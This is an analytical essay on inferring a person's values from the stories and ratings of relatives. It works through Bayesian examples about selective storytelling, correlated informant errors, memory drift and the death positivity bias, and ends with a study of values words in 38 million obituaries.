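Selecting stories works the same way. Suppose that family and independence pulled Ruth in opposite directions on 20 occasions. If she valued family more, she had a 70% chance of choosing it each time. If she did not, the chance was 40%. The doctor starts with a 50% credence that she valued family more. The daughter, sitting beside her father, tells him about five of these occasions, and Ruth chose family in all five. Every story is true, but what the doctor should conclude depends on how the daughter picked them.

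The witness may tell the first five episodes that come to mind, regardless of how they ended. The episodes are then a random sample. The chance that all five show Ruth choosing family is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, if Ruth put family first, and 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, if she did not. The first figure is 16.4 times the second, so the probability that Ruth put family first is 16.4 ÷ 17.4, or 94%.

Alternatively, the daughter may tell every family-first episode that comes to mind but only one in four of the others, and stop after five stories. If Ruth put family first, the share of family-first episodes among the stories her daughter tells is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × ¼), or 90.3%. If she did not, it is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × ¼), or 72.7%. The chances that all five stories are family-first are 0.903⁵, or 60.1%, and 0.727⁵, or 20.3%. The ratio of these chances is now 2.95, and the doctor should be 75% confident that Ruth put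 family first.

The daughter may instead search her memory until she has five family-first episodes. Twenty occasions almost certainly include at least five if Ruth put family first, but they also do 94.9% of the time if she did not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.05, so the doctor should be 51% confident that Ruth put family first, barely more than before he asked.

| How the daughter picks her stories | Chance of five family-first stories if Ruth put family first | Chance if she did not | Doctor's conclusion |
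|---|---|---|---|
| Tells whatever comes to mind | 16.8% | 1.0% | 94% |
| Tells family-first episodes four times as readily | 60.1% | 20.3% | 75% |
| Searches for five family-first episodes | nearly 100% | 94.9% | 51% |

The doctor will seldom know which of these the daughter is doing. If he considers all three equally likely, he can average each column of chances, which gives 59.0% and 38.8%, and conclude that there is a 60% probability that Ruth put family first. The probability that the daughter was searching for family-first stories also rises, from a third to 66%, because a searcher is the most likely of the three to produce a perfect set.

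A story of the kind a witness usually leaves out can be strong evidence. Suppose the daughter is four times as likely to tell a given family-first episode as one in which Ruth chose independence, and one of her five stories shows Ruth choosing independence. The doctor's confidence that Ruth put family first should then be 46% instead of 75%. That one story outweighs the other four because a daughter who usually leaves such stories out is much more likely to tell one if there are many of them.

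The doctor can also ask for more stories than a witness searching for family-first episodes could easily find. If he asks for twelve and hears twelve family-first episodes, he should be 94% confident that Ruth put family first, even if the witness was searching for them. If the witness tries just as hard and runs out after eight, that probability falls to about 2%. This last inference works only if he knows there were 20 episodes to choose from.

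### When silence is informative

Economists study selective telling with disclosure games, in which an interested party decides which facts to reveal. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can reveal or conceal any fact about his product but cannot lie. The buyer knows the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. If the buyer can also tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the sale.

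Suppose Ruth's husband wants her kept on a ventilator. He can either prove how strongly she wanted to go on living, on a scale from 0 to 10, or keep quiet. If the doctor took silence to mean an average of 5, the husband would reveal anything above 5. Silence would then mean 5 or less, with an average of 2.5, so he would do better to reveal a 3, 4 or 5 as well. The argument repeats until only a husband whose figure is 0 has no reason to speak. The doctor can therefore assume the worst about anything the husband withholds.

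Real relatives can be silent because they have nothing to tell. Milgrom acknowledges that his result needs a buyer who can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Suppose Ruth was equally likely to want the ventilator or to refuse it, there is a 60% chance that she told her husband which, and he reports her wish only if she wanted it. He is then silent whenever she would have refused (probability 0.5) and whenever she wanted it but never told him (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). His silence raises the probability that she would have refused from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. That figure would be 100% if she was certain to have told him, but only 53% if there was a 10% chance that she had.

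Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he heard. The daughter who searches for five family-first stories behaves like this salesman. The doctor learned almost nothing from her stories because each counted only as for or against. If she had to pick her five strongest examples, he could also learn from their strength. If they were all cancelled lunches, he could infer that Ruth made few greater sacrifices.

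Unlike this buyer, a doctor usually cannot check the stories and may not know which conclusion the daughter favours. A salesman always wants a sale, but a daughter may want her mother to live or want her mother's suffering to end, and may not be sure which she wants.

Consulting a relative on the other side does not always solve the problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that under some conditions, when concealing facts hurts the speakers, each reveals more if the others do. When revealing facts hurts them, each reveals less if the others reveal more, and an additional speaker can leave the listener worse off. It is painful to tell a doctor that Ruth was sometimes cruel to those who helped her, so the daughter and her uncle may each leave it to the other.

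### Flattery that more ratings cannot remove

Informants also rate people as well as telling stories about them. Suppose a relative rates how much Ruth valued independence, and affection always adds the same amount:

rating = value + affection + noise

Averaging removes the noise but not the bias, as with the relatives who all admired self-reliance. The sum of value and affection is identifiable, meaning enough data would determine it, but neither part is identifiable by itself. An average rating of 8 could come from a value of 6 plus 2 points of affection, 5 plus 3, or 8 plus none. All three predict the same ratings, so no number of ratings can distinguish them.

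More ratings can even mislead. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine ratings put the average between about 7 and 9, and 900 put it between about 7.9 and 8.1. If Ruth's true score is 6, both ranges miss it, but the narrower one looks far more trustworthy.

It helps more to ask the same relative about several values. If the daughter gives independence an 8 and thrift a 5, and she inflates both scores by the same amount, the true gap is still 3. The doctor may need only the order, since he has to know which of Ruth's values should prevail when they conflict. But a daughter who admires independence and finds thrift embarrassing will inflate independence more, and then the order may be wrong too.

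### Combining several informants

If some informants are more accurate than others, the learner should trust them more. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each informant's accuracy without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for errors in patient records. It needs several observers who answer many of the same questions. The learner can start by treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It then estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake, and uses these rates to re-estimate the answers. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

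The recomputed answers can differ from the majority's. Suppose Ruth's brother is right 90% of the time and two cousins are each right 60% of the time. He answers yes to a question, and they both answer no. His answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and each cousin's multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. If the odds start even, they end at 4 to 1, so yes is 80% likely.

The method can estimate accuracy without an answer key because accurate informants agree with one another more often. Suppose the brother is right 90% of the time, the husband 80% and the daughter 70%, and that they err independently. The brother and husband will then agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions, the brother and daughter on 66%, and the husband and daughter on 62%. The learner sees only these three figures, but can work backwards. For any two informants,

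2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

The left side is 0.48 for the brother and husband, 0.32 for the brother and daughter, and 0.24 for the husband and daughter. Multiplying the two figures that involve the brother and dividing by the third gives 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90% for the brother.

The square root could also be −0.8, because the same agreement would arise if the three informants were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that the learner has to rule out this negative solution by assumption, for instance by specifying that one informant is right more often than wrong. Most people would accept that assumption about a brother.

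Independence is much harder to assume. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies it as the model's key assumption. It means that once we know the true answer, learning that one informant got it wrong must not help us predict whether another did. Suppose the husband and daughter have swapped stories for years and agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%, although neither has become more accurate. The calculation now estimates accuracy at 97% for the husband, 82% for the daughter and 75% for the brother. The brother is really the most accurate of the three, but the method ranks him last because he does not share the others' mistakes.

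### How much five relatives are worth

When errors are correlated, the average of several informants is less precise than their number suggests. If each informant's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* informants has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *n*

An average of *m* independent informants has variance σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent informants that the group is worth:

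*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between relatives' errors is 0.6, five relatives are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Thirty are worth 1.63, and no number of relatives can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. If each relative's rating is typically off by 2 points, the average of five is off by about 1.65, compared with 0.89 if their errors were independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) drew the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits as remarkably low.

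The figure of 0.6 is an assumption about Ruth's family. Researchers have measured such correlations among AI systems that judge text, where they can check thousands of answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Across four sets of questions, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors.

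Accurate judges can also have the most similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models that were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The same may be true of families. Ruth's husband and daughter may know her best because they spent the same years with her, but those years may also have given them the same blind spots.

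A less knowledgeable outsider can therefore add more than another close relative. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5% correct. But the three leading models got 93.3% by themselves, so independence did not fully make up for lower accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. By the same reasoning, a doctor who has heard from three of Ruth's relatives might do better to call a former colleague than a fourth relative.

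Retelling is an extreme case of dependence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes that a personal archive link each record to the records it came from, so that a reader can trace every claim to its original source. Five summaries of one diary entry then count as one source. Suppose only the daughter heard Ruth say outside the nursing home that she would rather be dead, and the daughter then told her father and uncle. If hearing the remark first-hand would triple the odds that Ruth would refuse the ventilator, a doctor who counts three independent reports multiplies the odds by 27 and goes from 50% to 96%, when he should go no higher than 75%. Asking each relative "Were you there?" would prevent the mistake, but people can forget where they heard a story. Alpay and Alpay also point out that missing links conceal dependence, and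 that sources with separate origins may still be correlated.

### What makes correction possible

The learner needs information whose errors differ from the family's in a known way, such as dated records. Suppose Ruth's old pocket diaries mention eight of the times when family and independence conflicted, and she chose family in four of them. If the daughter has told all four of those stories over the years but only one of the others, she is about four times as likely to tell a story in which Ruth chose family. Eight episodes give only a rough estimate, but the daughter's stories alone would have provided none. The diaries also show that the daughter had other stories to tell, which makes her silence about them informative.

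The date that matters is when someone wrote the record. Alpay and Alpay distinguish the time of an event from the time of recording, since a note made that evening and a memoir written twenty years later can describe the same day. Even a complete diary would not settle what Ruth's reasons were.

Informants with different loyalties can set bounds on a person's true score. Suppose Ruth's relatives rate her independence at 8 on average, and a former sister-in-law who never forgave her for a quarrel rates it at 4. If affection only raises ratings and dislike only lowers them, the true score lies between 4 and 8, apart from noise. The midpoint is no better an estimate than other values in that range, because nothing shows that the two biases are equally strong. The bounds also assume that everyone regards independence as a virtue, but the sister-in-law might call Ruth fiercely independent as a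 criticism. A neighbour or colleague with no strong feelings about Ruth would be more useful for correcting flattery, though they saw less of her life.

Calibration measures an informant's errors directly. Someone asks the daughter to describe living people who can answer for themselves, such as her father and her friends, and compares her descriptions with how they describe themselves. If she rates them 2 points too high on average, the learner can subtract 2 from her rating of Ruth.

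The same approach works for yes-or-no judgments. Suppose that when the daughter describes living people, she says they chose family in 90% of the episodes in which they did, and in 40% of those in which they did not. She then says that Ruth chose family in 70% of episodes. Since

share she reports = 0.4 + (0.9 − 0.4) × true share

the true share is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that this correction does not require informants to err independently. Independence matters when the learner has to infer error rates from the pattern of agreement. With known error rates, the learner can correct each relative's report separately, although combining the corrected reports still means allowing for shared errors.

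The informant's answers have to depend on the truth. If the daughter said "family" in 90% of the episodes in which people chose family and in 85% of the others, an error of 2 percentage points in the share she reports would shift the corrected figure by 40 points. With her actual rates, the same error shifts it by 4 points.

Calibration need not take long. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four known goals and five responses to each. Measuring several kinds of error takes more data, and Hossain and colleagues used 100 questions with trusted answers to choose between ways of combining judges. A researcher could collect that much from a family, but a doctor who must decide about a ventilator this week would have to use error rates from studies of other families.

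All such corrections assume that the informant's error rates are the same for Ruth as for the people on whom they were measured. *Noisy-Label Calibration* warns that a single correction may fail if error rates vary from case to case. The daughter may describe her mother more generously than she describes her friends, and more generously still since the stroke. If she says Ruth chose family in 60% of the episodes in which Ruth chose independence, instead of the 40% measured on other people, the same report of 70% implies a true share of 33%. Using the 40% rate, the doctor would have wrongly concluded that Ruth usually chose family.

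## Experiments on how people remember and judge others, living and dead

The daughter's errors can change after someone has measured them. Memories shift with time and retelling, and a death can change how people judge the person who died. Psychologists have studied these changes in experiments, which give some idea of which way informants are likely to err.

### How honest memories drift

Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) is the classic work on how expectations fill gaps in memory. Bartlett had English readers study a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it out from memory at intervals ranging from minutes to years. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. They changed canoes to boats, and left out the ghosts or explained them in ordinary terms. Bartlett published examples rather than averages, so his work shows the direction of the error but not its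 size.

In errors of this kind, an informant remembers something different from what they saw. If Ruth's daughter is sure that her mother could not bear help, she may remember Ruth refusing a lift that Ruth in fact grumbled about and then accepted. According to the research summary in *Remembering and Communicating Climate Change Narratives*, repeated retelling makes a story simpler, more coherent and closer to what both the teller and the audience expect. A story that Ruth's family tells well because they have told it often may therefore be one of their less accurate ones.

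Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people reconstruct their own past by starting with how they are now and applying a theory about whether such things change. In an experiment he ran with Michael Conway, students took a study-skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them before the course, which made the course look useful. Ross was writing about people's memories of themselves, but relatives may well remember each other in the same way. If Ruth's brother thinks that character never changes, he may remember her as having been much the same forty years ago as she was last Christmas. A doctor who asks him when a story happened, to find out whether Ruth later gave up the value it shows, would then get an old date attached to a recent impression.

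The feelings attached to a memory can also change. In diary studies, people write down events, rate how pleasant or unpleasant each one felt, and rate the same events again later. Unpleasant feelings usually fade faster than pleasant ones, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. The husband may remember that Ruth shouted at a neighbour who brought her soup after the hip operation. But if the memory no longer hurts, he may tell it as a funny story about her spirit, and the doctor will not learn how angry she was. He remembers the facts correctly but makes an error in how he interprets them and passes them on.

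### When telling changes the teller

The husband in the previous examples shaded what he said about Ruth to console his family. Research on the "saying-is-believing" effect suggests that he may come to believe his shaded version. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes demonstrated the effect in 1978, and psychologists still use versions of their procedure. In the procedure that *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* describes, participants read about a person whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad. They then describe the person, without naming them, to a listener who likes or dislikes that person and supposedly has to pick them out of a group. Participants adjust the description to suit the listener's attitude, and their own memory of the person is later biased in the same direction.

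*The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* distinguishes two steps. A speaker whose listener dislikes the person being described first chooses more negative words, and then remembers the person more negatively. Giving the description matters, because Higgins and Rholes did not find this shift in memory among people who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a description.

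Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, extended the procedure to audiences of several people. Speakers tuned their messages when they saw the audience as a single unit and trusted it as a source of knowledge, and the tuning then biased their own impressions. Ruth's relatives probably see one another this way, so the same effect is likely in her family.

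What an informant says about Ruth changes what the informant remembers about her. This makes interviewing the husband alone a weaker remedy, because even with nobody to console, he might still give the doctor the consoling version.

Conversation can also make people forget. When someone recalls part of what they know about a subject, the related parts they leave out become harder to recall. Alexandru Cuc, Jonathan Koppel and William Hirst showed in 2007 that this can happen to listeners too. People studied the same material, then one recalled some of it aloud while another listened. Both later had more trouble remembering related material the speaker had skipped than unrelated material nobody had mentioned.

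Suppose the daughter often tells the family how Ruth nursed her mother, but leaves out that Ruth would have preferred to find her mother a good home. Everyone at the table may gradually forget that detail, so that an omission from the story becomes a real gap in their memories. A story about Ruth's bookkeeping, which never comes up, is unaffected. Because the relatives share the same gaps, they make the kind of correlated error that makes five informants worth fewer than two. A relative who missed those conversations, such as the brother who moved away, may be the only one who still remembers the detail.

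Most experiments on these effects use short texts or word lists that participants have no reason to care about. Ruth's husband has gone over his memories of her for almost fifty years, which could have protected them or given them far more opportunities to drift. The experiments show that memories can drift and in which direction, but the effect sizes they measured do not carry over to a marriage.

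### Kinder judgments of the dead

Ruth is still alive, but learners often need to know about people who have died. Scott Allison and Dafna Eylon reported in 2005 that people judge someone more favourably if they believe that person is dead, and named this the death positivity bias. Chandaman's doctoral thesis, *The Death Positivity Bias* (2025), reviews their work and adds seven experiments.

Allison and Eylon's participants read about Erik Sullivan, a fictional businessman who founded a company in 1937 and made it very profitable. Half read that he died in 1985 and half that he was still living. Those who thought he was dead rated him as a better leader, as more inspiring, and as having sacrificed more for the company. In a follow-up, participants judged the company to be in better financial health when they read that Sullivan was dead, whether the text described him as good or bad at his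 job.

In a later experiment by the same group, 66 people rated a fictional woman, did another task and then rated her again as if a year had passed. Ratings rose among those who learned she had died in the meantime and stayed the same among those who learned she was alive. The researchers also examined newspaper and magazine coverage of eight celebrities and found that 58% of 290 articles from their lifetimes were positive, compared with 76% of 407 published after their deaths. The difference fits the bias, but journalists also choose different subjects when someone has just died.

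Public opinion can shift much more. Chandaman cites Polish polls about President Lech Kaczyński. In mid-2008, only 35% of respondents judged him positively. A month after he died in a plane crash in 2010, 65% did, and two years later 57% still did. National mourning and sympathetic coverage probably explain part of the change, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of knowing he was dead.

Bering, McLeod and Shackelford (2005), in *Reasoning about Dead Agents Reveals Possible Adaptive Trends*, came closer to isolating the effect of a person's death on how others judge him. They showed 52 American students photographs of three young men with neutral expressions, matched for attractiveness, and had them rate each man from 1 to 10 on a long list of traits. A week later the students returned, heard that one of the men had died over the weekend, and rated all three again. Ratings of the dead man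 rose and ratings of the other two did not, so repeating the task cannot explain the change. The rise was largest for traits such as kindness and ethical behaviour, which Bering and colleagues also found emphasised in obituaries.

The students knew nothing about any of these men, so their new ratings cannot reflect better information. But they rated three faces twice and heard in between that one of the men had died, so they could have guessed what the researchers were studying. Some may have given the ratings that seemed decent or expected.

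Joseph Hayes (2016) came closer to studying real informants by asking people to describe someone they knew. In an experiment with 76 participants, those who imagined that the person had recently died used more positive words and fewer negative ones than the others did, whether or not they were close to the person. In a second experiment, 101 participants described people they liked or disliked, and they described even disliked people more favorably when they imagined them dead. Chandaman lists effects equal to 16% of the variance in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

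Participants in the second experiment also rated traits, and the imagined death raised their ratings of good traits but did not lower their ratings of bad ones. When they described a dead person in their own words, they mentioned fewer faults, but they still acknowledged those faults on a questionnaire that listed them. If relatives do the same, asking them to "tell me about her" will produce a more flattering picture than asking whether she was ever selfish or unkind.

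Hayes explains the praise as a defence against the fear of death. People want to believe that others will remember them well, so they remember the dead well. In a third experiment, with 111 people, writing something like a eulogy for a close person reduced the number of death-related words that came to mind, but writing one for a disliked person did not. Since participants had praised disliked people too, fear of death cannot be the whole explanation. In an interview, *Scientist explains the psychological function of eulogizing the deceased* (Dolan, 2016), Hayes cautioned that people may not react to an imagined death as they would to a real one.

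### Seven experiments on ordinary strangers

People already have expectations of business leaders and presidents, and opinions about their own acquaintances, so Chandaman tested whether the bias appears for ordinary people whom participants had never met. In each experiment, people in Britain read a short description of someone and then rated that person. The descriptions were the same except that some readers learned that the person had died.

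The first description was deliberately bland. Ella grew up near Luton, worked in human resources in London, moved back, married a colleague and liked walking and live music. Her death made no difference to how people rated her. From the second experiment on, Chandaman used ambiguous descriptions. Sam, for example, had few contacts with others and "felt he/she didn't really need to rely on anyone", which could make Sam seem independent or aloof.

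The table gives the overall difference between ratings of the dead and the living in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The last column lists the ratings that were significantly higher for the dead after Chandaman corrected for testing several ratings at once.

| Experiment | Participants | What else differed | Overall effect | Significantly higher for the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
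| 1 | 199 students | Nothing; the description was neutral | 0.03 | None |
| 2 | 175 students | Description of Alex or Sam | 0.39 | Respect |
| 3 | 327 adults | Person was British or Andorran | 0.26 | Respect |
| 4 | 161 students | Person was British or Russian | 0.49 | Morality, respect, overall |
| 5 | 148 adults | Participants' own views on social norms | 0.36 | None |
| 6 | 155 adults | Article for or against respecting the dead | 0.47 | Warmth, liking, overall |
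| 7 | 719 adults | Audience that liked or disliked the person | 0.51 | All except competence |

In a meta-analysis of the six experiments that used ambiguous descriptions, Chandaman found an overall effect of 0.42. This means that a randomly chosen rating of a dead person would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a living person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the largest experiment, the difference was half a point on a seven-point scale. Without that experiment, the combined effect was 0.37.

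Chandaman grouped the ratings into three domains, and the bias was largest for morality, at 0.45, followed by sociability at 0.36 and competence at 0.17. But the morality domain combines two scales, and the bias was larger for respect, at 0.48. Ratings of whether someone was moral, good and ethical rose by 0.32, slightly less than ratings of liking or warmth. Chandaman points out that the questions about respect resemble the familiar instruction to respect the dead, so some participants may have been following it.

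The means in the first experiment imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.31, which makes an effect as large as 0.42 unlikely for Ella but does not exclude a smaller one. The result for Ella therefore does not show that death matters only when a description leaves room for interpretation. Chandaman never compared neutral and ambiguous descriptions within one experiment, and presents the role of ambiguity as an inference. If that inference is right, vague words such as "fighter" should be especially open to kinder readings after a death.

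Chandaman looked for a cause of the bias in three experiments and did not find one. In the fifth experiment, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "people should not badmouth the dead." On average they disagreed, and those who agreed more did not show a larger bias. In the sixth, an article defending the custom of speaking well of the dead had no more effect than one attacking it. But both experiments were too small to detect a modest influence, and Chandaman did not check whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

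The seventh experiment used the idea behind saying-is-believing. Before rating Alex, participants had to describe him to people who liked him or to people who disliked him. With a friendly audience, those who thought Alex was dead rated him 0.71 points higher overall than those who thought he was alive. With an unfriendly audience, the gap was 0.35 points. If the audience had no influence on the bias, a difference this large between the two gaps would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time, which misses Chandaman's corrected threshold of 0.83%. The audience's opinion of Alex was also evidence of how likeable he was. The thesis therefore leaves open whether friendly listeners strengthen the bias. The question deserves a larger test because people usually talk about their dead with others who loved them.

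### People who behaved badly

Some studies suggest that people judge the dead more extremely, not more kindly. In an experiment with 113 people that Allison, Eylon and colleagues reported in 2009, participants judged a moral leader more moral and an immoral leader more immoral if the leader was dead.

Gordillo, Mestas and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mortality Salience and Type of Life on Personality Evaluation*, found something similar with 135 female students in Mexico. The students saw a photograph of a young woman surrounded by five words about her life, either pleasant, such as "family" and "optimism", or unpleasant, such as "abuse" and "poverty". A sixth word said whether she was alive or dead. When the words were unpleasant, the students rated her emotional stability at 3.2 out of 9 if she was dead and 4.3 if she was alive. When the words were pleasant, her death made no significant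 difference to this rating. Gordillo and colleagues suggest that the students protected themselves from thoughts of their own death by blaming hers on her character. But the students may also have taken an early death as one more sign of a troubled life, and reasonably judged her to be less stable.

A larger experiment in South Korea points the other way. In *사망의 원인이 사자의 도덕성에 따라 사자 인상에 미치는 효과*, a study of how cause of death affects impressions of moral and immoral people, 현 and 박 (2024) gave 341 adults a description of a fictional man. In one version he was scrupulously honest and helped a colleague win promotion. In the other he got a colleague fired with invented evidence and kicked a stray dog. Participants rated both versions higher on five of six measures, including morality, if he had died.

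Measured against the spread among people who read the same description, the rise in morality ratings was about 0.35 standard deviations, close to Chandaman's 0.32. The effects explained no more than 0.5% of the total variance because almost all of it came from whether the man was good or bad. The descriptions were also unambiguous, which counts against the idea that the bias depends on ambiguity.

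The immoral man's morality score was 1.2 out of 7 when he was alive and only about 1.5 when he was dead. People who know something clearly bad about a person evidently still remember it after that person dies, but they may stop mentioning it, which is the more realistic danger for a learner.

### Impressions that resist correction

The timing of an act also affects how much it counts. In another experiment from the 2009 series, with 130 participants, believing a man was dead made people judge him more kindly if he had reformed before the end of his career and more harshly if he had gone bad. Newman and colleagues (2010) found more generally that people weigh someone's behavior at the end of life very heavily, even when the person had behaved differently for far longer. They proposed that people see the last change as revealing the true self, because a dead person can no longer change back.

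This could lead Ruth's relatives to give her final year too much weight compared with the previous 77. On Phillips and Wendler's view, a late change should count for a lot if she really had given up her earlier values, but for much less if she was only in pain or a bad mood.

An impression of a dead person is also harder to correct than one of a living person. In 2005, Eylon and Allison told participants about a woman who did something moral or immoral and then either died or went on living. They later gave participants information that contradicted their first impression. Participants changed their minds significantly less if they believed she was dead, and a second experiment found the same with real people. Chandaman lists samples of 87 and 70, and reports that the effect in the first experiment accounted for 23% of the variance. That is a large effect, but samples this small often produce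 overestimates.

Some of this resistance may be reasonable. New information about a living woman may show that she has changed, which matters for predicting how she will behave, and nobody needs to make that prediction after she dies. But a learner who wants to know what she valued needs people to take evidence about her past as seriously after her death as they would have during her life.

This makes mistaken impressions harder to correct, because it affects how people treat the evidence that could correct them. Suppose Ruth dies and a judge must decide what she would have wanted done with her house. Her pocket diaries show that she often put her independence ahead of her family. Her brother may still insist that family came first, even though he would have accepted the same diaries while she was alive. The judge may resist them too, having already formed an impression of Ruth from the testimony.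 It would be safer for the judge to read the diaries before hearing the relatives.

### From praise to values

People can rate someone favourably and still understand that person's values correctly. One reader may call Sam aloof when he is alive and another may call him self-reliant when he is dead, but both understand that he valued his independence. The experiments mostly measured how much people approved of someone. They did not test whether participants correctly identified what the person cared about, so they don't show how often a learner would reach a false conclusion.

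Praise would mislead the learner if it exaggerated some values more than others. Bering and colleagues found the largest rise for traits such as kindness, and Chandaman found a larger rise for moral and social qualities than for competence. If reports of values follow the same pattern, relatives will exaggerate a dead person's devotion to others more than their ambition. A judge might then overestimate how much Ruth would have wanted to leave to her family.

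The order in which people rank someone's traits may stay the same after death, however. In Chandaman's largest experiment, participants rated Alex highest on competence, followed by morality, respect, liking and warmth, whether he was alive or dead. Death only narrowed the gap between competence and morality, from 0.50 to 0.19 points. In the other five experiments with ambiguous descriptions, only liking and respect changed places, and their ratings were close to begin with. These are ratings of traits rather than values, but they suggest that a learner should trust large differences in relatives' reports more than small ones.

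It is also unclear how much of this applies to people who loved the dead person. Chandaman thinks the effect could be stronger in real life, where grief and funerals add to it. But relatives know far more about the person than a participant who has read a few paragraphs, and that knowledge may make a kinder interpretation harder.

The best evidence on real bereavement in Chandaman's review comes from Futterman and colleagues (1990), who compared 212 widowed older adults with 162 who had not lost a spouse. The widowed rated their marriages more favourably 2, 12 and 30 months after the death. More depressed people rated their marriages worse if they had not lost a spouse, but better if they were widowed. The ratings began only after the deaths, so some of the widowed may really have had happier marriages. Still, the opposite pattern among the widowed suggests that grief affects how people describe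 a marriage, and that a learner should be most careful with praise from the informant who is suffering most.

Ruth's relatives are grieving too, although she has not died. The experiments compared dead people with living ones who were apparently well, and Chandaman suggests that future studies include people who are gravely ill or permanently absent, to find out whether death itself causes the bias. Without such a comparison, the doctor cannot tell whether three weeks of Ruth's silence have already led her family to describe her more kindly.

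## What families write and tell about their dead

Most participants in those experiments judged strangers, while families write obituaries, give eulogies and repeat stories for decades about people they knew. Researchers seldom know what the dead person was like, so they can't simply count the errors in these accounts. But they can see how the accounts change with the period, the occasion and the teller, and those changes aren't evidence about the person.

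Suppose that Ruth dies, and that the judge who must decide about her house reads the obituary her daughter wrote.

### What 38 million obituaries contain

Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, analysed American obituaries published on Legacy.com between 1998 and 2024, which averaged about 175 words. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts what people care about into ten broad values. A program searched each obituary for 1,068 words linked to those values.

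| Value | Rough meaning | Words that count | Obituaries with such words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | faithful, church | 80% |
| Benevolence | Care for people one is close to | caring, mother | 76% |
| Universalism | Concern for all people and for nature | justice, community | 36% |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | independent, creative | 30% |
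| Hedonism | Pleasure | enjoyed, laughter | 28% |
| Achievement | Success through competence | expertise, experience | Under 25% |
| Conformity | Restraint and respect for rules | served, law | Under 25% |
| Power | Status and dominance | strong, fight | Under 25% |
| Security | Safety and stability | health, surviving | Under 25% |
| Stimulation | Variety and excitement | energy, enthusiasm | Under 25% |

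The third column shows how crude the method is. "Mother" counts towards benevolence, so a bare list of relatives can score as devotion to them. "Church" counts towards tradition even if it only gives the location of the funeral. If Ruth's daughter writes that her mother put up a strong fight after her hip operation, the program will record a concern with power.

Men's obituaries contained more conformity words than women's, probably because the list of those words includes "served". Markowitz and colleagues found that obituaries mentioning military service scored higher on conformity, and they suggest that the words reflect duty rather than submissiveness. They also checked whether names such as Faith and Ward had distorted the results, and got consistent results without them.

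Fischer and colleagues found that word counts were a poor guide to students' values even though the students were writing about themselves. An obituary also reflects someone else's memory and motives. Markowitz and colleagues had no record of what the dead people valued, so their study measures what families write but cannot show how accurate it is.

Bering and colleagues found that obituaries emphasised kindness and ethical behaviour more than achievement or social skills. In their research, students' ratings of a dead stranger had risen most for the same kind of trait, which suggests that obituary writers exaggerate it too. But relatives mostly see a person at home, where they can observe more kindness than professional success, so the emphasis could partly be an honest report of what they saw.

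### How much the writer's period matters

Markowitz and colleagues found that obituaries of men contained more words about achievement and power, and obituaries of women more about benevolence and pleasure. Obituaries of older people contained more words about tradition and conformity, and fewer about benevolence and self-direction. The largest difference was the decline in self-direction words with age, a correlation of −0.19, which accounts for about 3.5% of the variation between obituaries. Some of the differences may be real, since people born in the 1920s may well have cared more about religion than people born in the 1970s. Others may reflect what writers expect of an old woman or a young man, and a reader cannot distinguish the two using the obituaries alone.

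Sudden changes are easier to interpret. In the first three months of the COVID-19 pandemic, benevolence scores averaged 0.37 standard deviations lower than in the two months before. For comparison, men and women differed by about 0.15. People who died in the spring of 2020 had lived almost the same lives as people who died the previous winter, and they had surely not cared much less about their families. Something about the writers or their circumstances must have changed, unless the pandemic greatly altered who died or whose families published an obituary.

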